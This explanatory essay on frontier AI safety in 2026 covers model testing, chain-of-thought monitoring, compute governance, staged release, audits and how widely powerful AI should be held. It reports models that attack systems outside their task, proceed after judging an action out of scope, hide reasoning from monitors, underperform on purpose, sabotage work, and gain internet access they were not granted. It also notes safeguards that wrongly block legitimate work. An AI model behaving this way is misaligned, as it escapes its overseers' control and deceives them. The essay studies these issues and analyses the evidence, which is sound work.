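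Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind this decision. Developers want a model that persists when a task becomes difficult, but such a model may also keep going when it should ask for permission. An assistant that stopped at every obstacle would be safe but nearly useless, which was also the problem with Bostrom's sealed box.

On the day news of the shelving appeared, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans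 to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not what happens when people use the finished model.

### Evidence about a model's values

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour. If so, safety depends heavily on how well anyone can predict what a model will do when it has a real opportunity to misbehave.

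Most of the evidence comes from watching models in tests. In one set, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and placed decoys nearby, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of these tests, while its successor, Astra, never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

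The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result. It tested models on simulated cybersecurity tasks where they could attack targets outside their instructions by inserting malicious code into software that others relied on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set.

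OpenAI's usual safeguards can't explain the disagreement, because they were not restraining the models in either test. One possible explanation is that OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, which also require skill. If Sol and Astra had each attempted the attack in half their runs, Sol would have needed to succeed in 13% of its attempts and Astra in 58% to produce AISI's figures. So the increase could reflect greater ability with no change in inclination. But AISI also found that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, which is evidence about inclination. Good behaviour around one kind of temptation did not carry over to another.

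AISI warned that the models' awareness of being in a simulation might have influenced some of this behaviour. A model might behave better because it detected a test, or worse because it concluded that nothing in the simulation was real, so a test could be misleading in either direction.

A perfect test result doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If customers then give it a million tasks, it will misbehave about 1,000 times. Testers can look for the situations most likely to cause trouble, as OpenAI did with its decoys, but they have to think of those situations first. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the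 failures into new tests.

A second source of evidence is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which can reveal what it plans to do. But OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. They still weaken the evidence that Astra behaves well, because some of that evidence comes from the same monitors.

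Training can make this worse. If the software that grades a model's work also penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing such reasoning without changing what it does. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the chain of thought.

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it works, and OpenAI uses detectors of this kind to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. These detectors can recognise some patterns that researchers have learned to look for, but nobody can yet get a complete list of a large model's goals by examining its insides.

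### What monitoring can do

Because the evidence about values is weak, OpenAI also checks Astra's reasoning and actions while it works. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, for misuse and stop it.

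Monitoring also has to be fast. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained internet access it was not supposed to have. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. An agent working 50 times as fast as a person could do about three weeks of full-time work in that time. The guidelines OpenAI published a week later recommend pausing a run automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert within a set period.

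OpenAI stopped most work with its most capable models after this incident. It resumed on 1 October without internet access for models in training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a layered approach, from training to public release, that combines alignment, isolated computers, monitoring and safeguards that block actions.

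Layered safeguards help only to the extent that they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three rely on reading the model's chain of thought, a model that hides its plans could get past all of them. OpenAI says its monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as capabilities increase.

### Chips and electricity

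Some restraints depend on the world outside the model. An AI developer can't train a large model without chips and power, whatever the developer or the model wants. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this need gives governments an unusually good way to control AI development. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can count chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

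A law can limit its scope to large training runs. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The number of operations is clearly defined, and a developer can calculate it before training starts.

But better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with about 4 × 10²³ five years later, far below the threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the law would then cover many more developers, including some that posed little danger.

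Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of five to 13 each year. A trained model is also a file, so a thief who copies it avoids the cost of training.

Genewein and colleagues point out that cheap access to older abilities may not be enough in a contest, such as the one between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, because each side wants better systems than the other. Control over chips will therefore probably last longer as a way to influence who has the strongest AI than as a way to keep dangerous AI scarce. (The shortages of chips and power also slow everyone down, which gives governments some time.)

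### Restricted access and staged release

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can decide who uses it and later withdraw it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) lists access control among five current safeguards, along with filtering dangerous material out of training data, further training, monitoring, and testing before release.

OpenAI controlled access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. It released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone approved for its most advanced security programme. According to OpenAI, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model had already helped to develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel,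 the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

A company might give defenders a model first so that they can fix flaws before attackers get a comparable one. Suppose half of the machines that still have a flaw are repaired every two months. If attackers get a comparable model six months after the defenders, one machine in eight will still be vulnerable, compared with half if they get one after two months. Staged release therefore protects less when rivals catch up quickly. It also does little for equipment that nobody repairs, such as an old machine in a hospital.

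Restricted access fails if someone steals the model, or if a rival releases one just as capable. OpenAI also reports that groups are trying to *distil* its models, which means copying some of the models' abilities by training another model on their answers. Some approved customers may also be dishonest.

Most people use a less powerful version with built-in refusals, which they can try to get round by *jailbreaking* the model. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A high refusal rate stops casual users more reliably than patient ones, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and other safeguards may catch those that the model accepts.

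A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives up all of these controls. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its refusals and run it privately, and the developer can't undo the release. So a developer who is unsure about a model has a reason to limit access first, since it can still widen access later.

Release dates also don't protect anyone from a model that causes trouble during training, as the September incident showed. This is why OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level.

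### Who checks the developer?

OpenAI's guidelines would let several senior managers review each safety case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any one of them could veto a training run. This is better than leaving the decision to the manager who wants the run to go ahead. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, which can replace them.

Outside auditors can find problems a company has missed. In early October, just after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its security, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

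An audit depends on what the auditors can see, whether they understand it, who pays them, and what happens if they object. Inspectors who receive a finished model for a few days can't learn much about how its developer trained it. GovAI researchers have therefore proposed embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company and study its systems and practices directly. Over time, familiarity could make the assessors less independent, a problem bank supervisors know.

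So far, most of the new standards are voluntary. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for overseeing AI, but that it did not seek to impose requirements on developers. Four days later, three American agencies published ten practices for managing incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend independent auditors, strict limits on network access, and restarting work only when senior leaders accept the risk.

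A developer can ignore a voluntary standard just when following it becomes expensive. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government define hazard levels for AI, as it does for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories, and specify the safeguards for each. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The proposal's weakness is its hazard scale, because new software can make an existing AI model more dangerous without anyone altering the model, whereas plutonium's properties don't change.

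### A new case for limiting capability

OpenAI's documents of September 2026 put alignment first. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposed limits on capability as well. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the proposal's two principles are that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these could rise over time, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

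One argument is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This is close to Pettit's argument that people with a kind master are still not free. If people can't understand what a system is doing, they can't tell whether it is still serving them, and they may be unable to correct it if it isn't.

A limit on AI systems needs a measure, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. The measure is precise, but it doesn't account for the model's tools, how many copies are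 running, or what the model does with its abilities.

Downes (2026) reads OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a commentary that shares the original's title, *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposed ceiling rises as confidence grows, so the criticism is fair if developers judge their own confidence. The proposal would be stronger if someone other than the developers could refuse to raise the ceiling. On the same day as the proposal, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. His company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

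### A million careful owners

All these controls become harder to maintain as more people have the technology. Bostrom examines this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been mostly beneficial or mixed in their effects, but humanity might one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it.

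"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by Nick Bostrom, describes an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. In reality, a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes a large industrial effort. Cities have survived partly because the few people who would like to destroy one can't. Everyone has therefore been relying on an inability argument about other people, and better technology could make it fail.

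The chance that somebody misuses a technology depends on how many people have it. If *N* people each have an independent chance *p* of misusing it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The table uses a chance of one in a million for each holder.

| Number of holders | Chance that at least one misuses it |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

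If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of them is unsafe is about 63%. To bring that below 1%, each person's chance would have to be below about one in 100 million, and no test of character is that accurate. If the one-in-a-million chance is per year, so is the 63%.

But misuse doesn't always succeed. If a million people have the technology and defences stop 99 out of 100 attempts to misuse it, the chance of a successful misuse falls from 63% to 1%, the same as if only 10,000 people had the technology and there were no defences. So whether it is safe for many people to have a technology depends on how much damage one successful misuse would do and how easily others could prevent it.

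Bostrom argues that a world with a black ball might need policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to stop any state. He illustrates the policing by imagining that everyone wears a device that records their surroundings, with officers ready to intervene. He recognises that a government could use the same equipment to make itself impossible to remove. Stopping a million possible murderers this way would require giving a few people almost complete power over everyone else.

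### Few holders or many

Keeping dangerous AI in few hands reduces the number of people who might misuse it, but it increases the danger that those who control it will dominate everyone else. The simplest version is to let a few companies or governments have the strongest models and stop the technology from spreading further. OpenAI's vetted-access programmes do this on a small scale for cybersecurity.

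A small number of holders is safe only if each is very unlikely to misuse what it has, for example by staging a coup. If ten holders each have a 5% chance of doing so, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Each of them might also control far more than any one of a million private owners would.

At the other extreme, developers could publish their models for everyone. Supporters argue that wide access prevents any one group from dominating, lets independent researchers find faults, and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. The last argument is strong for software, because one repair can protect millions of machines, but weaker for disease, because a new vaccine takes time to test, manufacture and distribute. So it could make sense to share a model's programming skills widely while restricting what it can do with biological viruses, if developers can separate the two.

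OpenAI supports competition between many companies, partly to prevent a concentration of power. But it says that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Competition therefore protects people from a single ruler but also gives each developer a reason to be less careful. Common rules could reduce this pressure if they applied to all the main competitors.

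In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour something closer to ordinary regulation. They argue against limiting AI to a few organisations, because this would concentrate power and make society depend on a small number of safeguards. They would put most defences where the harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud, but an email provider can filter fraudulent messages. Hospitals can repair their software, and laboratories can check who orders dangerous materials. These defences would help against people who misuse AI and people who can do harm without it.

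Developers already face some rules. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how its practices fit with California's law and with the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. Laws on hacking, fraud and negligence also apply.

Ordinary regulation usually improves after accidents, as when investigators study a plane crash and regulators change the rules for later planes. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern reasonably well. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and added safeguards in response. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore convincing for harms that people can notice, survive and repair. It offers much less protection against a first accident too large to recover from. Several of the recent failures also happened inside a developer's own systems, before there was a product for a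 regulator to inspect.

Some arrangements fall between restricting access to a few people and opening it to many. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends giving several independent groups access to powerful AI so that none has it alone. A system could also be open to many people but require two separate authorities to approve its most dangerous uses. If each authority had an independent 1% chance of approving a harmful use, the chance that both would approve it is one in 10,000. But if each also wrongly refused one good request in ten, again independently, together they would block 19% of good requests.

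The calculation works only if the two authorities are independent. A company that appoints both, or a government that controls both, can replace whichever one refuses. In the valley, a second key would do very little to protect the farmers if the council chose who held it.
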